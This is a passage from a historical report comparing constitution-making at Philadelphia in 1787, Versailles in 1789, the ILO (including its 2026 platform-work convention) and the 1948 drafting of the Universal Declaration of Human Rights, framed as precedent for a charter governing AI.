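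The delegates both argued and bargained. Before the sessions opened, Pennsylvania's delegates wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote in the convention. The Virginians stopped them, expecting that it would be easier to persuade the small states to give up equality during debate, but they were wrong. On 30 June Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find "some foreign ally" to take them by the hand. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that the country had to be united, by the sword if persuasion failed. Each man later restated his threat as a warning. The small states kept their equal vote in the Senate, which Elster thinks still distorts American politics.

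In return, the large states had obtained a promise that the Senate could neither introduce nor amend money bills, but the convention restored the right to amend before it ended. Elster's later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, suggests that delegates can break such deals more easily than legislators because a constitutional convention meets only once, while legislators face the same colleagues the next year.

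### The bargain over slavery

Nobody at the convention represented the roughly 700,000 people held in slavery, nearly a fifth of the population. About 25 of the 55 delegates owned slaves, according to Alderfer in *CC Day 73*. The Native nations whose land the new government would claim also had no representatives. No woman was a delegate, and very few women could vote for those who chose the delegates.

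The southern states won an early concession when the convention agreed to count three fifths of the enslaved population in allotting seats in the House of Representatives. That gave slaveholders extra seats for people who could not vote. In August the delegates had to settle two more questions. The draft barred Congress from stopping the import of slaves, which several delegates found intolerable. It also required a two-thirds vote for navigation acts, the laws favoring American ships. New England wanted these laws, but the South feared they would raise its freight costs.

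John Rutledge of South Carolina warned on 22 August that his state, North Carolina and Georgia would not sign without protections for slavery, as Teaching American History recounts. A committee then linked the slave trade to navigation acts, proposing that Congress could ban the trade from 1800 and pass navigation acts by a simple majority. On 25 August the South Carolinians asked for 1808 instead and got it by seven states to four, with New England voting in favor. According to the National Park Service, Morris proposed that the text use the word "slaves" and name the states responsible, but the finished Constitution refers only to "such persons".

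South Carolina kept its side of the bargain four days later. When one of its delegates tried to restore the two-thirds rule for commerce, his cousin General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney opposed him, praising New England's "liberal conduct", and the state voted with the North. Madison explained in a footnote that Pinckney meant the permission to import slaves, and that the two sides had reached an "understanding". The same day, with no state dissenting, the convention agreed that people who escaped slavery across a state line must be handed back. The delegates later forbade any amendment of the slave-trade clause before 1808, a protection they gave to no individual right.

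This evidence comes mainly from Madison, whose notes may be unreliable. The Quill Project's *25 August* summarizes the legal historian Mary Sarah Bilder's argument that he probably wrote this part of them in 1789 and may have improved his own remarks against slavery. But the official journal separately recorded the states' votes, which show the trade well enough. Historians disagree more about whether the Constitution as a whole favored slavery. Paul Finkelman, whom Public Discourse quotes, concludes that it "did favor slavery", while Law & Liberty's *The Legend of the Proslavery Constitution* rejects that reading. The people harmed by the August bargain had no votes or threats with which to influence it.

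### From thirteen states to nine

Rhode Island had sent no delegates to the Constitutional Convention, so requiring unanimous ratification would have doomed the Constitution from the start. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Magical Number Nine and the Ratification of the Constitution* (2022) describes the debate over how many states to require instead. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed seven, a bare majority. Others wanted all thirteen, but only Maryland voted for that. Edmund Randolph of Virginia argued for nine because it was familiar. The Articles of Confederation already required the consent of nine states to declare war, borrow money or approve a treaty.

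The framers chose state conventions over state legislatures to ratify the Constitution for reasons of both principle and political calculation. Madison wanted deputies of the people to approve the text so that it would stand above the state legislatures. King observed that it would have to pass only one chamber in a convention but two in most legislatures, and that legislators would be reluctant to vote away their own power.

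The nine-state rule bound only the states that ratified, so one state could no longer block all the others, as it could under the Articles. A state that refused would instead be left outside the new union, and the pressure on it to join grew with each new member. New Hampshire became the ninth state on 21 June 1788. Virginia and New York, without which the union would hardly have worked, followed within five weeks. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

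### A promise that won votes

Every state present had voted against a bill of rights in the convention's last week. Mason thought a committee could write one in a few hours. Others answered that the states had their own declarations of rights and that the new government would have no power to infringe them. Mason refused to sign the Constitution, as did Randolph and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts. Randolph wanted the state conventions to propose amendments and a second general convention to settle them.

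Opponents of the Constitution objected that it lacked a bill of rights, and in Massachusetts they probably had a majority when the state's convention met in January 1788. The Constitution's supporters had insisted that the states accept or reject it as written. They now offered to ratify first and recommend amendments afterward, and persuaded the popular governor, John Hancock, to present a list of nine. Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168. Four of the next five states to ratify also recommended amendments.

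The recommended amendments were not binding, and once the Constitution was in force its supporters could have ignored them. Madison had thought a bill of rights of little use. But he had to beat James Monroe for a seat in Congress in a district where many voters doubted the Constitution, and he promised them amendments. Two states were still outside the union, and Virginia and New York had formally asked Congress for a second convention. Madison dreaded a second convention, and he could prevent it with the fewest concessions by keeping his promise.

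On 8 June 1789 Madison introduced his proposals in the House. He included many of the rights that the states had asked for, among them free speech, jury trial and protection from arbitrary searches, but left out most of the proposals that would have weakened the new government, such as limits on its power to tax. The Senate removed the amendment he valued most, which would have protected conscience, the press and jury trial against infringement by the states. Congress sent twelve amendments to the states, which by December 1791 had ratified the ten now known as the Bill of Rights. For more than a century these amendments restrained only the federal government, and they did not protect people enslaved under state law.

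### The galleries at Versailles

Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, which had not met since 1614, to raise revenue after a very poor harvest and a harsh winter. He allowed the Third Estate as many deputies as the clergy and nobility combined but did not decide whether the three orders would vote separately or by head. Many deputies arrived with written instructions to insist on separate voting and to give the king an absolute veto. In June 1789 the Third Estate declared itself the National Assembly, most of the other deputies eventually joined it, and the Assembly released its members from their instructions. Sieyès argued that deputies could form a common will only if they were free to listen and change their opinions.

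The setting made this difficult. The Assembly had about 1,200 members and crowded galleries. Members read most of their speeches from a script, and the press printed them. When the king moved troops toward Versailles in July, the Comte de Mirabeau warned him that the soldiers might remember that they were men, and that the people of Paris could hardly stay calm. The king offered to move the Assembly to a quieter town. The deputies feared the Paris crowd but needed it just as much, so they declined. The Bastille fell the next day, and the troops left.

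On the night of 4 August, with country houses burning, nobles and clergy competed to give up feudal privileges, partly out of fear and spite. After the bishop of Chartres proposed to abolish exclusive hunting rights, the Duc du Châtelet told his neighbors, "he takes our hunting, I'll take his tithe".

The Assembly had decided that same morning to open the constitution with a declaration of rights. It debated the articles from 20 to 26 August and adopted seventeen. It meant to add more once the constitution was finished, but never did. The Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen states that men are born free and equal in rights, and it protects opinion, property and the accused. Under Article 16, a society that does not secure rights or separate powers has no constitution. According to the preamble, the declaration was written so that citizens could compare the acts of those in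 power with the text at any moment. This is close to what a charter must do in Weingast's model. The king withheld his assent until 5 October, after a crowd led by Parisian market women had reached Versailles.

In late August three radical leaders met privately with Jean-Joseph Mounier, who wanted a British-style monarchy. They offered him an upper house and an absolute royal veto on three conditions: the king would give up the right to dissolve the legislature, the upper house could only delay bills, and regular conventions could revise the constitution. Mounier refused, saying he could not trade away a principle, though later historians thought he was simply sure of winning. The radicals then insisted on roll-call votes and circulated their opponents' names in Paris. The upper house lost by 849 votes to 89, and the king ended up with a veto that could only delay. Elster attributes much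 of the defeat of both the upper house and the absolute veto to fear.

The constitution took two more years because the deputies were also governing the country. In June 1791 the king tried to escape and was caught at Varennes. He accepted the finished text in September because he would otherwise have lost the throne, and voters never ratified it. It gave the vote to men who paid a minimum amount of tax, which excluded women and several million poorer men, and it did not apply in the colonies, where slavery continued. The framers had also passed Robespierre's motion to bar themselves from the first legislature. Elster gives them some credit for setting aside their own interests, but the ban left inexperienced legislators to run a new system of government.

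The French constitution of 1791 was extremely hard to amend. It barred the first two legislatures from proposing any amendment and then required three in a row to request one, so it could not be revised until 1801 at the earliest. On 10 August 1792, with the country at war and the king vetoing emergency measures, armed Parisians stormed his palace. The legislature suspended him and called a new convention, which abolished the monarchy. The amendment rules had slowed down the people who followed them, but neither the king nor the radicals wanted to save the settlement enough to defend it against the other side.

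### How the Declaration became law

The Declaration survived the constitution as a statement of ideals, but it had no legal force for most of the next century and a half. French courts did not set statutes aside, partly because the revolutionaries had distrusted judges and forbidden them to obstruct the legislature. The preamble to the constitution of 1958 expressed attachment to the rights of 1789, but a government representative assured the drafting committee that the preamble would not bind lawmakers. The same constitution created a Constitutional Council, whose main job was to keep parliament from legislating on matters reserved to the government.

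In 1971 the French government wanted to stop the writer Simone de Beauvoir and others from registering an association in support of a banned Maoist newspaper. A court ruled that officials had no power to refuse, so the government put a bill through parliament that would let a judge review an association before it gained legal standing. The president of the Senate, Alain Poher, referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which struck down the central provision on 16 July.

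The right to form associations is not in the Declaration of 1789, whose drafters mistrusted organized groups. The Council found it in the "fundamental principles recognized by the laws of the Republic", a phrase from the preamble of the 1946 constitution, to which the 1958 preamble refers. By treating the 1958 preamble as binding, however, the Council also gave legal force to everything else it mentions, including the Declaration. The Declaration thus became enforceable law 182 years after it was adopted, through a court that nobody had designed for the purpose. In 1973 the Council used the Declaration's guarantee of equality to strike down part of a tax law. In 1974 Parliament let any sixty deputies or sixty senators refer a bill to the Council, which gave every sizable opposition a reason to invoke the Declaration. Since 2010, people involved in a court case have also been able to challenge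 laws already in force.

### Whether secrecy helped

Elster expects secrecy to produce more bargaining, because nobody has to present a demand as good for the country, and also better discussion, because people can admit that an opponent has convinced them. This differs from a common reading of the two cases, in which secrecy makes for better bargaining and publicity for better argument. He found some exceptionally fine reasoning and some exceptionally hard bargains in Madison's notes, but neither in the French records, where every speaker appealed to the public interest. He came across no case of a French deputy publicly changing his mind, though he says he may have missed some in more than twenty thousand pages.

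Publicity therefore improved French speakers' manners more than their arguments. Manners still have some value, as an example from Philadelphia suggests. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who had invested only in federal debt, argued that the new government should take over only federal debts. Elster suspects that in front of an audience he would at least have included the states' debts. The slavery bargain is a harder case for defenders of secrecy, because closed doors made it easier to strike and it benefited only the people in the room.

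The comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the French assembly was also twenty times larger, ran a government and had armed crowds nearby. The American process was also only partly secret. Ten months of public debate followed the closed summer convention, and the demand for a bill of rights, which the delegates had dismissed there, prevailed. Elster recommends closed committees and open plenary sessions, and thinks Spain came closer to the right balance in 1978 than either Philadelphia or Paris.

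### Whether the crisis helped

Elster's best-known claim about constitutions is that they need calm and impartial authors if they are to last for generations, but countries seldom write them except in an emergency, when fear and threats are strongest. Without an emergency, he argues, the effort tends to fail because nobody has to reach an agreement. His examples are Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where reform stalled for lack of urgency. He cites Sweden's 1974 constitution as a rare one written in calm times.

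Both assemblies support the claim that crisis creates the opening for a new constitution. Congress had failed for years to amend the Articles of Confederation, and the French crown had not called the Estates-General for 175 years. In the American case, however, belief mattered more than hardship. Elster describes a prosperous economy in 1787 and a widespread conviction that the country was badly governed.

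The evidence that crisis leads to worse drafting is much more mixed. The French constitution of 1791 supports this claim, since it had a single chamber and few restraints on an impassioned majority. Jefferson thought Shays' Rebellion had also frightened the Americans into overreacting, and Elster is inclined to believe him. But the American constitution has lasted, even if it is a statistical exception among constitutions. The Declaration supports the claim least, because the deputies wrote it in a week, three weeks after the panic of 4 August, and it has long outlived the constitution they spent two years writing. A short list of principles may be easier to write quickly than a working system of government.

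In his later chapter, Elster partly changed his mind about passion. He accepted that fear and enthusiasm can help people overcome their interests, and that the French might not have broken with feudalism if they had met behind closed doors. He still wanted framers to meet away from the fighting. Germany's assembly of 1919 met in Weimar to get away from the violence in Berlin, and Ecuador's framers of 2007 and 2008 worked in a village behind police roadblocks. He had also suggested delaying when a new constitution takes effect, so that its framers could not be sure whom it would favor, but conceded that a country in crisis can rarely wait.

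## The International Labour Organization, 1919 and 1944

The Paris peace conference of 1919 created the International Labour Organization (ILO), which gives votes to employers and trade unions as well as governments. Everyone who voted at Philadelphia in 1787 or Versailles in 1789 represented a territory or one of France's three estates. The ILO writes treaties on working conditions, called conventions, and governments hold half the votes on them. No other United Nations agency works this way, which makes the ILO the closest precedent for letting companies and citizens vote on a charter for AI.

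### The Labour Commission

Industrialization had made it hard for a country to protect its workers alone. If it shortened the factory day or banned a poison, its manufacturers' costs rose and foreign rivals could undercut them. In 1906 European governments signed two treaties in Bern to address this. One restricted night work by women, and the other banned white phosphorus, which rotted the jaws of match workers. During the First World War, governments needed to avoid strikes in munitions plants, so they gave union leaders seats on production boards and even in cabinets. The unions wanted labor terms in the peace treaty in return for their cooperation.

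The victors were also afraid of revolution by the time they met. The Bolsheviks had held power in Russia for more than a year, an armed rising had just failed in Berlin, and communists took over Hungary in March 1919, while the conference's Labour Commission was finishing its work. In the preamble it drafted for the ILO's constitution, the commission blamed bad working conditions for "unrest so great that the peace and harmony of the world are imperilled".

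The commission had fifteen members from nine countries, all chosen by governments. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Belgium had two seats each, and Cuba, Czechoslovakia and Poland had one each. Samuel Gompers, the head of the American Federation of Labor, chaired it. The other members included George Barnes, a former union leader in the British cabinet, Émile Vandervelde, a Belgian socialist minister, and several civil servants and law professors. Germany, Russia and the colonies had no seats. No women were members, though the commission heard a deputation from women's organizations.

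The members worked from a British draft that gave each government two votes and its country's employers and workers one each. Gompers wanted one vote for each of the three, because a government and employers voting together could otherwise outvote the workers three to one. The French, Italian and Cuban members agreed with him. The British and Belgians answered that only national authorities could turn a convention into law, so a text that most governments disliked would have no effect. A narrow majority voted to keep two votes for each government.

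A second dispute was over how far a convention would bind member countries. The British draft would have required a country to ratify every convention unless its legislature rejected the text within a year. The Americans could not accept this because labor law in the United States was mostly a matter for the individual states. Under the compromise, each government must submit a convention to its legislature, which remains free to reject it.

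The plan went into the Treaty of Versailles. Employers and workers had no vote on whether to create the new organization, though they received votes within it. The first conference met in Washington in October 1919, and the first convention it adopted limited industrial work to eight hours a day. The United States hosted the conference but was not a member, because the Senate would not approve the treaty.

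### How a convention passes

The procedure has changed little since then:

1. The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, puts a subject on the agenda. It has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. Delegates usually discuss a draft at two yearly conferences.
2. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker. The government nominates the last two, but it has to agree on them with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organizations. If it sends only one of the pair, that delegate may speak but not vote.
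3. Delegates vote individually, so a worker can vote against her own government. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast.
4. Every government must bring the adopted text before its legislature or other competent authority within a year, or eighteen months in exceptional cases, even if its delegates voted no.
5. A state that ratifies has to apply the whole convention and report on it. The ILO accepts no reservations, the opt-outs from single clauses that many treaties allow. A state that does not ratify owes only occasional reports on its law and practice.

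The ILO has 187 member states. With every seat filled, the conference has 748 votes, of which governments hold 374, employers 187 and workers 187. If everyone votes, a convention needs 499 votes to pass. The table shows what happens when all the employers vote no. The figures would be the same if all the workers did.

| Who opposes or abstains | For | Against | Share in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
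| Employers oppose, everyone else in favor | 561 | 187 | 75.0% | Adopted |
| Employers and 31 governments oppose | 499 | 249 | 66.7% | Adopted |
| Employers and 32 governments oppose | 497 | 251 | 66.4% | Rejected |
| Employers oppose, 94 governments abstain | 373 | 187 | 66.6% | Rejected |
| Employers and workers oppose all governments | 374 | 374 | 50.0% | Rejected |

Neither employers nor workers can block a convention alone, but either group can do so with about a sixth of the government votes. Governments have 374 votes and cannot pass anything that both groups oppose. Employers and workers together also have 374, so they need a third of the government votes to pass a text.

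Delegates who want to block a convention can sometimes do so more effectively by abstaining than by voting no. Abstentions don't count as votes cast, and a vote is void if the votes for and against total less than half the delegates attending. In 2005, delegates voted 288 to 8 for a convention on fishing crews, but most of the employers abstained. The 296 votes cast were one short of the quorum, so the convention failed. The conference passed a revised version two years later.

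### Philadelphia, 1944

The ILO outlived the League of Nations, which the wartime victors had also created, partly because it had members the League lacked. The United States joined the ILO in 1934 but never joined the League. Unions and employers also had their own reasons to keep the ILO going. In 1940, with Geneva surrounded by Axis territory, the staff moved to a university campus in Montreal. The League dissolved itself in April 1946. That December the UN General Assembly approved an agreement recognizing the ILO as a specialized agency, and the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes the ILO as the first such agency.

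In spring 1944, before the Normandy landings, delegates from 41 countries met in Philadelphia to decide what the organization was for. Their declaration opens with the principle that "labour is not a commodity". This is a claim about how workers should be treated, not a description of the labor market, where employers do buy labor at a price. Unlike farmers selling wheat, workers must deliver what they sell in person, so the terms of the sale determine how they live. The American Congress had used almost the same words in 1914 to shield unions from antitrust law, and Gompers had pressed for them in Paris. The 1919 text held only that labor should not be regarded "merely" as a commodity, a qualifier the Philadelphia delegates dropped.

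Four years before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they also declared that all human beings, irrespective of race, creed or sex, have a right to pursue their well-being in freedom and dignity. They gave the ILO the task of judging all international economic policy by this standard. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which governments designed in July 1944, never accepted the ILO's authority to judge their policies.

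The declaration created no legal duty in 1944, but two years later the conference annexed it to the constitution, which is hard to amend. An amendment needs two thirds of the conference's votes and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including five of the ten with the most industry. The annexed text has had legal effects since. In May 2026, for example, the International Court of Justice cited its words on freedom of association when deciding whether workers have a right to strike.

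### Ratification and sanctions

Because states choose which conventions to ratify, protection is uneven. The 1948 convention on freedom of association, No. 87, is one of the ILO's most basic texts, but China, India and the United States have not ratified it. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* reports 157 ratifications, and the Associated Press (2026) reports 158.

The ILO has two partial remedies for non-ratification, both of which rely on publicity. Since 1951 a committee of government, employer and worker representatives has heard complaints about union rights, including those against states that have not ratified Convention No. 87. In 1998 the conference declared that every member must respect the principles behind the fundamental conventions, whether or not it has ratified them.

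Unions and employers can file a representation against a government that has ratified a convention. Another state that has ratified it can file a complaint, which may lead to a Commission of Inquiry. If the government ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO constitution lets the Governing Body recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient". The ILO first used Article 33 in 2000, over forced labor in Myanmar, whose rulers then let in an ILO officer. They were also under pressure from Western sanctions, so it is hard to tell what the ILO achieved by itself.

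The second country was Belarus, in 2023, over the jailing of union leaders. By then, Belarus had ignored a Commission of Inquiry's recommendations for 18 years. Scoop's *This Year’s International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO* carried a statement welcoming the "overwhelming support" of governments and employers for the unions' proposal.

### Who speaks for workers

A government that picks a compliant union can effectively gain a third vote on top of its own two. The rule about the most representative organizations should prevent this, but it is hard to apply where unions compete. In 1921 the Dutch government passed over the country's largest union federation and chose a candidate backed by three smaller ones, which together had more members. The largest federation protested, and the League's world court sided with the government in its first opinion.

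Later disputes were about whether delegates were independent of their governments. Workers' delegates tried for years to unseat the man Mussolini sent to represent Italian labor. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected to sitting with managers of state factories, who took orders from the same ministry as the government delegates. The United States left in 1977, citing the erosion of three-party representation as one reason, and returned in 1980. The conference can refuse a delegate's credentials, but only by a two-thirds vote, which a dictatorship's allies can help block.

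Most of the world's workers have no union to represent them at the ILO. The ILO estimated in 2018 that two billion people, about 60 percent of those employed, worked informally, without legal or social protection. Defenders of the system point out that unions have sometimes represented informal workers. India's Self Employed Women's Association, a union, campaigned for the 1996 convention on people who do paid work at home, which passed although most employers abstained. Few other groups of informal workers have an organization of that size.

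### The right to strike

Convention No. 87 does not mention strikes. Over several decades the ILO's expert committee, which reviews governments' reports, came to read a right to strike into it. The employers began to challenge this reading in 1989, and they also denied that the experts had any authority to interpret conventions. In 2012 the employers, who hold a quarter of the votes, refused to discuss any case that touched on strikes. Their refusal was enough, without a vote, to stop the conference committee that questions governments about violations from examining any cases that year.

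In November 2023 the Governing Body sent the question to the International Court of Justice. On 21 May 2026 the Court held by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). The convention lets unions organize their "activities", and the Court found that the ordinary meaning of this word could cover strikes. It found further support in the convention's purpose and in two United Nations human rights treaties.

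Some participants had argued that the drafting records of an ILO convention deserve special weight because they preserve what employers, workers and governments agreed to. This is a serious argument, since reading a clause on strikes into the text later changes the bargain if one side would have refused that clause. The Court declined to treat ILO conventions differently from other treaties, and it also found the records inconclusive.

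The opinion leaves much open to dispute. It does not define when workers may strike. The unions had also wanted to ask whether the experts may interpret conventions, but the Governing Body removed that question before the vote. A commentary in Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the dispute.

### Platform work, June 2026

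The yearly conference opened in Geneva eleven days after the Court ruled against the employers, and delegates had a convention on platform work to finish. Platform workers get jobs such as deliveries, taxi rides or data labeling through an app, and software often sets their pay, ranks them and locks them out. The World Bank's estimates of their number range from 154 million to 435 million. Most companies class them as self-employed, so much labor law doesn't cover them, and they usually don't belong to unions.

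On 12 June the conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu (2026), in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, describe the eight as countries, but they were individual delegates. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives, lists only two governments that voted against, the United States and New Zealand, and eleven that abstained, including Britain, Germany and India. If each government's two delegates voted the same way, they cast 4 of the 8 votes against and 22 of the 36 abstentions. The rest must have come from employer or worker delegates, and employers seem more likely.

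The employers exerted their influence before the vote. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, records that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several articles in closed talks in the presence of the committee's chair, including the main rules on automated decisions and on locking workers out. De Stefano, a law professor, is well informed but not neutral, since he assisted the workers' side. The European Union's *ILC114* (2026) supports him on this point. Speaking for its member states, the EU complained that governments had received the deal as a "fait accompli" and called this unacceptable.

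Even with every seat filled, a united employers' group and those thirteen governments would have lost by 535 votes to 191. The workers probably made concessions for the reason the British gave in 1919, that a convention is worth little if nobody ratifies it, and governments ratify more readily when their employers do not object. The closed talks left few records, which may cause trouble later because a court interpreting these articles will have little besides the wording to rely on.

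The wording is loose in places. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers informal and self-employed workers as well as employees. States that ratify must make platforms do the following:

- Before people start work, the platform has to tell them whether automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about them, and how far this affects their conditions.
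- If software makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation.
- If software withholds pay, suspends an account or ends the engagement, the worker can ask for a review, "as appropriate".

States must also ensure "appropriate human involvement" in the explanations and reviews. De Stefano reads this as a right to a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, and the EU also welcomed a principle of human review. But the text sets no deadline beyond "without unreasonable delay" and does not explicitly require that the person be able to reverse the decision. A platform could argue that having an employee glance at the file is enough. A separate, non-binding Recommendation was supposed to provide detailed guidance, but the delegates ran out of time to finish it.

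MacDonald and colleagues, who advise companies, report that employers had also argued against these rules on the ground that the ILO has a mandate to regulate labor but not technology. This argument is weak where the software does a supervisor's job. The American delegate objected to binding rules in fast-changing parts of the economy, according to the Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. That objection is harder to dismiss, although vague wording such as "appropriate" leaves room to adapt. The head of the International Organisation of Employers was content with the result and welcomed that each country can still decide under its own laws who counts as an employee (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN labour organisation sets first international employment standards for gig workers*).

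The convention gives platform workers' own associations, where they exist, a modest role. Platforms must inform them about automated systems, and states must consult them before exempting any category of worker. But when carrying out the convention as a whole, states need to consult only the most representative organizations of employers and workers, which are usually the established ones.

The convention takes effect a year after two states have ratified it, and it binds only states that ratify. They cannot leave during its first ten years in force. After that, they can give notice only during the first year of each new ten-year period.

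## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1946 to 1948

On 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose thirty articles range from the right to life to the right to social security. It created no legal duty. Only governments voted on it, whereas employers and unions also vote on ILO conventions. However, campaign groups had done much to get work on it started.

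### Campaigners at San Francisco

The plan for the United Nations that four great powers drew up in 1944 mentioned human rights only in passing. Fifty countries met in San Francisco in 1945 to turn it into a charter. The US State Department brought consultants from 42 American organizations, largely to help win public support for the result at home. On 2 May several of them, including Frederick Nolde, who represented Protestant churches, and Joseph Proskauer of the American Jewish Committee, told Secretary of State Edward Stettinius that the UN needed a commission on human rights. He took up the demand, and the final UN Charter requires such a commission. Some Latin American governments wanted more, and Panama proposed putting a complete bill of rights in the Charter.

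The campaigners had won less than it seemed, because the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Governments could invoke this clause to shield racial segregation in the United States, labor camps in the Soviet Union and European rule over colonies. In 1947 the new Commission on Human Rights decided that it had no power to act on complaints. It therefore did nothing when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, one of the groups that the State Department had taken to San Francisco, submitted a petition on the treatment of Black Americans.

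Each of the Commission's eighteen members represented a government. Non-state actors could attend and speak but not vote. The United Nations' *Summary record of 34th meeting* (1947) lists union federations, Jewish and Catholic organizations, the International Council of Women and the Red Cross among those present in Geneva that December. Nolde also attended, still representing the churches.

### Humphrey's compilation and Cassin's redraft

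The Commission elected Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of President Franklin Roosevelt, as its chair. Peng-chun Chang, a Chinese diplomat and scholar, became vice-chair, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher, became rapporteur. These three were to write the first draft, but Chang and Malik disagreed about philosophy from the start, and the drafting fell to John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who ran the UN's human rights staff. Humphrey later recalled Chang advising him to drop his other duties and study Chinese philosophy for six months.

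John Humphrey and his UN staff compiled a draft of 48 articles from the world's constitutions and from proposals by governments and lawyers' groups, rather than starting from a theory. About 400 pages of notes showed which countries already recognized each right. This made the draft hard to attack, because a delegate who objected to a clause might find it in his own country's constitution. The method also favored countries that had written constitutions with long lists of rights, which in 1947 were mostly in Europe and the Americas.

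In June 1947 René Cassin, a French lawyer who had lost 29 relatives in concentration camps, reorganized Humphrey's draft. Glendon (2004), in *The Rule of Law in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, credits him with giving the list of rights a structure. Cassin compared the declaration to the portico of a temple. The preamble was the steps, and the principles of dignity, liberty, equality and brotherhood were the foundation. Four columns of rights stood on the foundation and supported a roof of three closing articles on duties, limits and the social order that rights require. Johannes Morsink, whose 1999 history of the drafting is the most detailed, estimates that about three quarters of Cassin's draft came from Humphrey's. Cassin won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1968 and for a long time received most of the credit for the declaration.

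Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile was a leading advocate of social and economic rights, such as work, schooling and an adequate standard of living. Glendon found that no country opposed these rights in principle, but that disagreement over them led to a long deadlock. The Soviet delegates held that such rights meant nothing without a strong state to provide them, but the Americans and British resisted this. Egypt and India did not want to call the rights fundamental, because poor governments could not deliver them soon.

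Cassin drafted an introductory article to break the deadlock, and Omar Loutfi of Egypt amended it. Under the final wording of Article 22, countries are to realize economic, social and cultural rights "in accordance with the organization and resources of each State". The word "organization" allowed the Americans to rely on markets and the Soviets on planning, while "resources" gave India and Egypt time to realize the rights. All but the Soviet bloc accepted the wording. The compromise worked by leaving the disputed question to each country, so it is hard to say when a government has broken the article.

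### How Article 1 changed

The drafters disagreed over the wording of the first article. In December 1947 it began "All men are born free and equal in dignity and rights" and asked them to act toward one another "like brothers". Hansa Mehta of India, who was also helping to write her country's constitution, objected that readers might take this to exclude women. Roosevelt replied that "men" was generally accepted to include everyone. According to the United Nations record, the Commission adopted the article unchanged by 12 votes to 0, with 5 abstentions, and then agreed to add a note explaining the word "men".

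Mehta objected to the phrase "all men" in the draft Declaration. Columbia University's *Article 1* recounts that the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, under the Danish campaigner Bodil Begtrup, pressed the same objection. In 1948 the human rights commission adopted a text from India and Britain that read "all people, men and women". According to National History Day's *The Gender Equality*, a student project that draws on Morsink, UN staff then typed "all human beings" by mistake and nobody pointed it out. The Declaration's best-known phrase may therefore be a clerical error, though Mehta and Begtrup had forced the commission to replace "all men". The usual story, repeated in Malay Mail (2023), is that Mehta changed "all men" to "all human beings".

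The second sentence stated that people "are endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Chang had asked for something besides reason because he wanted to include the Confucian idea of *ren*, roughly the awareness that other people are like oneself. The closest equivalent in the English text was "conscience".

In autumn 1948 the draft went to the General Assembly's Third Committee, where every member state had a seat. The committee spent 81 meetings on it and considered 168 proposed amendments, according to WordDisk's *Drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. Brazil wanted Article 1 to state that human beings are "created in the image and likeness of God". Belgium proposed deleting "by nature" because it thought the phrase would start long philosophical arguments. The United Nations' *Ninety-sixth meeting* (1948) records Chang's reply to Brazil. He said that China contained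 a large part of humanity and that its traditions differed from those of the Christian West. He had refrained from proposing that the Declaration mention good manners, which Chinese ethics valued highly, and he hoped his colleagues would show similar restraint.

Delegates also quarreled over "born". The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, observed that under feudalism people had plainly not been born free, as Morsink recounts in *Article by Article*. Pavlov thought that equality came from the structure of the state, not from birth. Santa Cruz moved to write "born and remain" free and equal, as in the French Declaration of 1789. Roosevelt objected that people obviously did not always remain so. Santa Cruz answered that her objection applied just as well to "born free". Cassin argued that the delegates represented the human community and could proclaim an ideal. The United Nations record gives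 the votes:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: "should be" in place of "are born" | 16 | 24 | 1 |
| China: delete "born" | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| China and Chile: add "and remain" | 14 | 23 | 4 |
| Belgium: delete "by nature" | 26 | 4 | 9 |
| Lebanon: insert "by their nature" | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| New Zealand: "bound in duty to one another as brothers" | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| Article 1 as amended | 26 | 0 | 8 |

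The only change that passed was the deletion of "by nature". National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights* reproduces remarks in which Chang explained that, without the phrase, believers could still find the idea of God in the article and people with other views could accept the same words.

### Agreeing on rights without agreeing on reasons

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, sent a questionnaire on human rights to about 150 thinkers. Sixty or seventy replied, including Mahatma Gandhi, Aldous Huxley and the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce. UNESCO's committee of philosophers concluded that people from very different traditions could accept much the same list of rights. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who introduced the published replies, argued that people could agree on rights without agreeing on the reasons for them. He recalled that when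 someone marveled that ideological enemies had agreed on a list, they replied that they did agree, "but on condition that no one asks us why".

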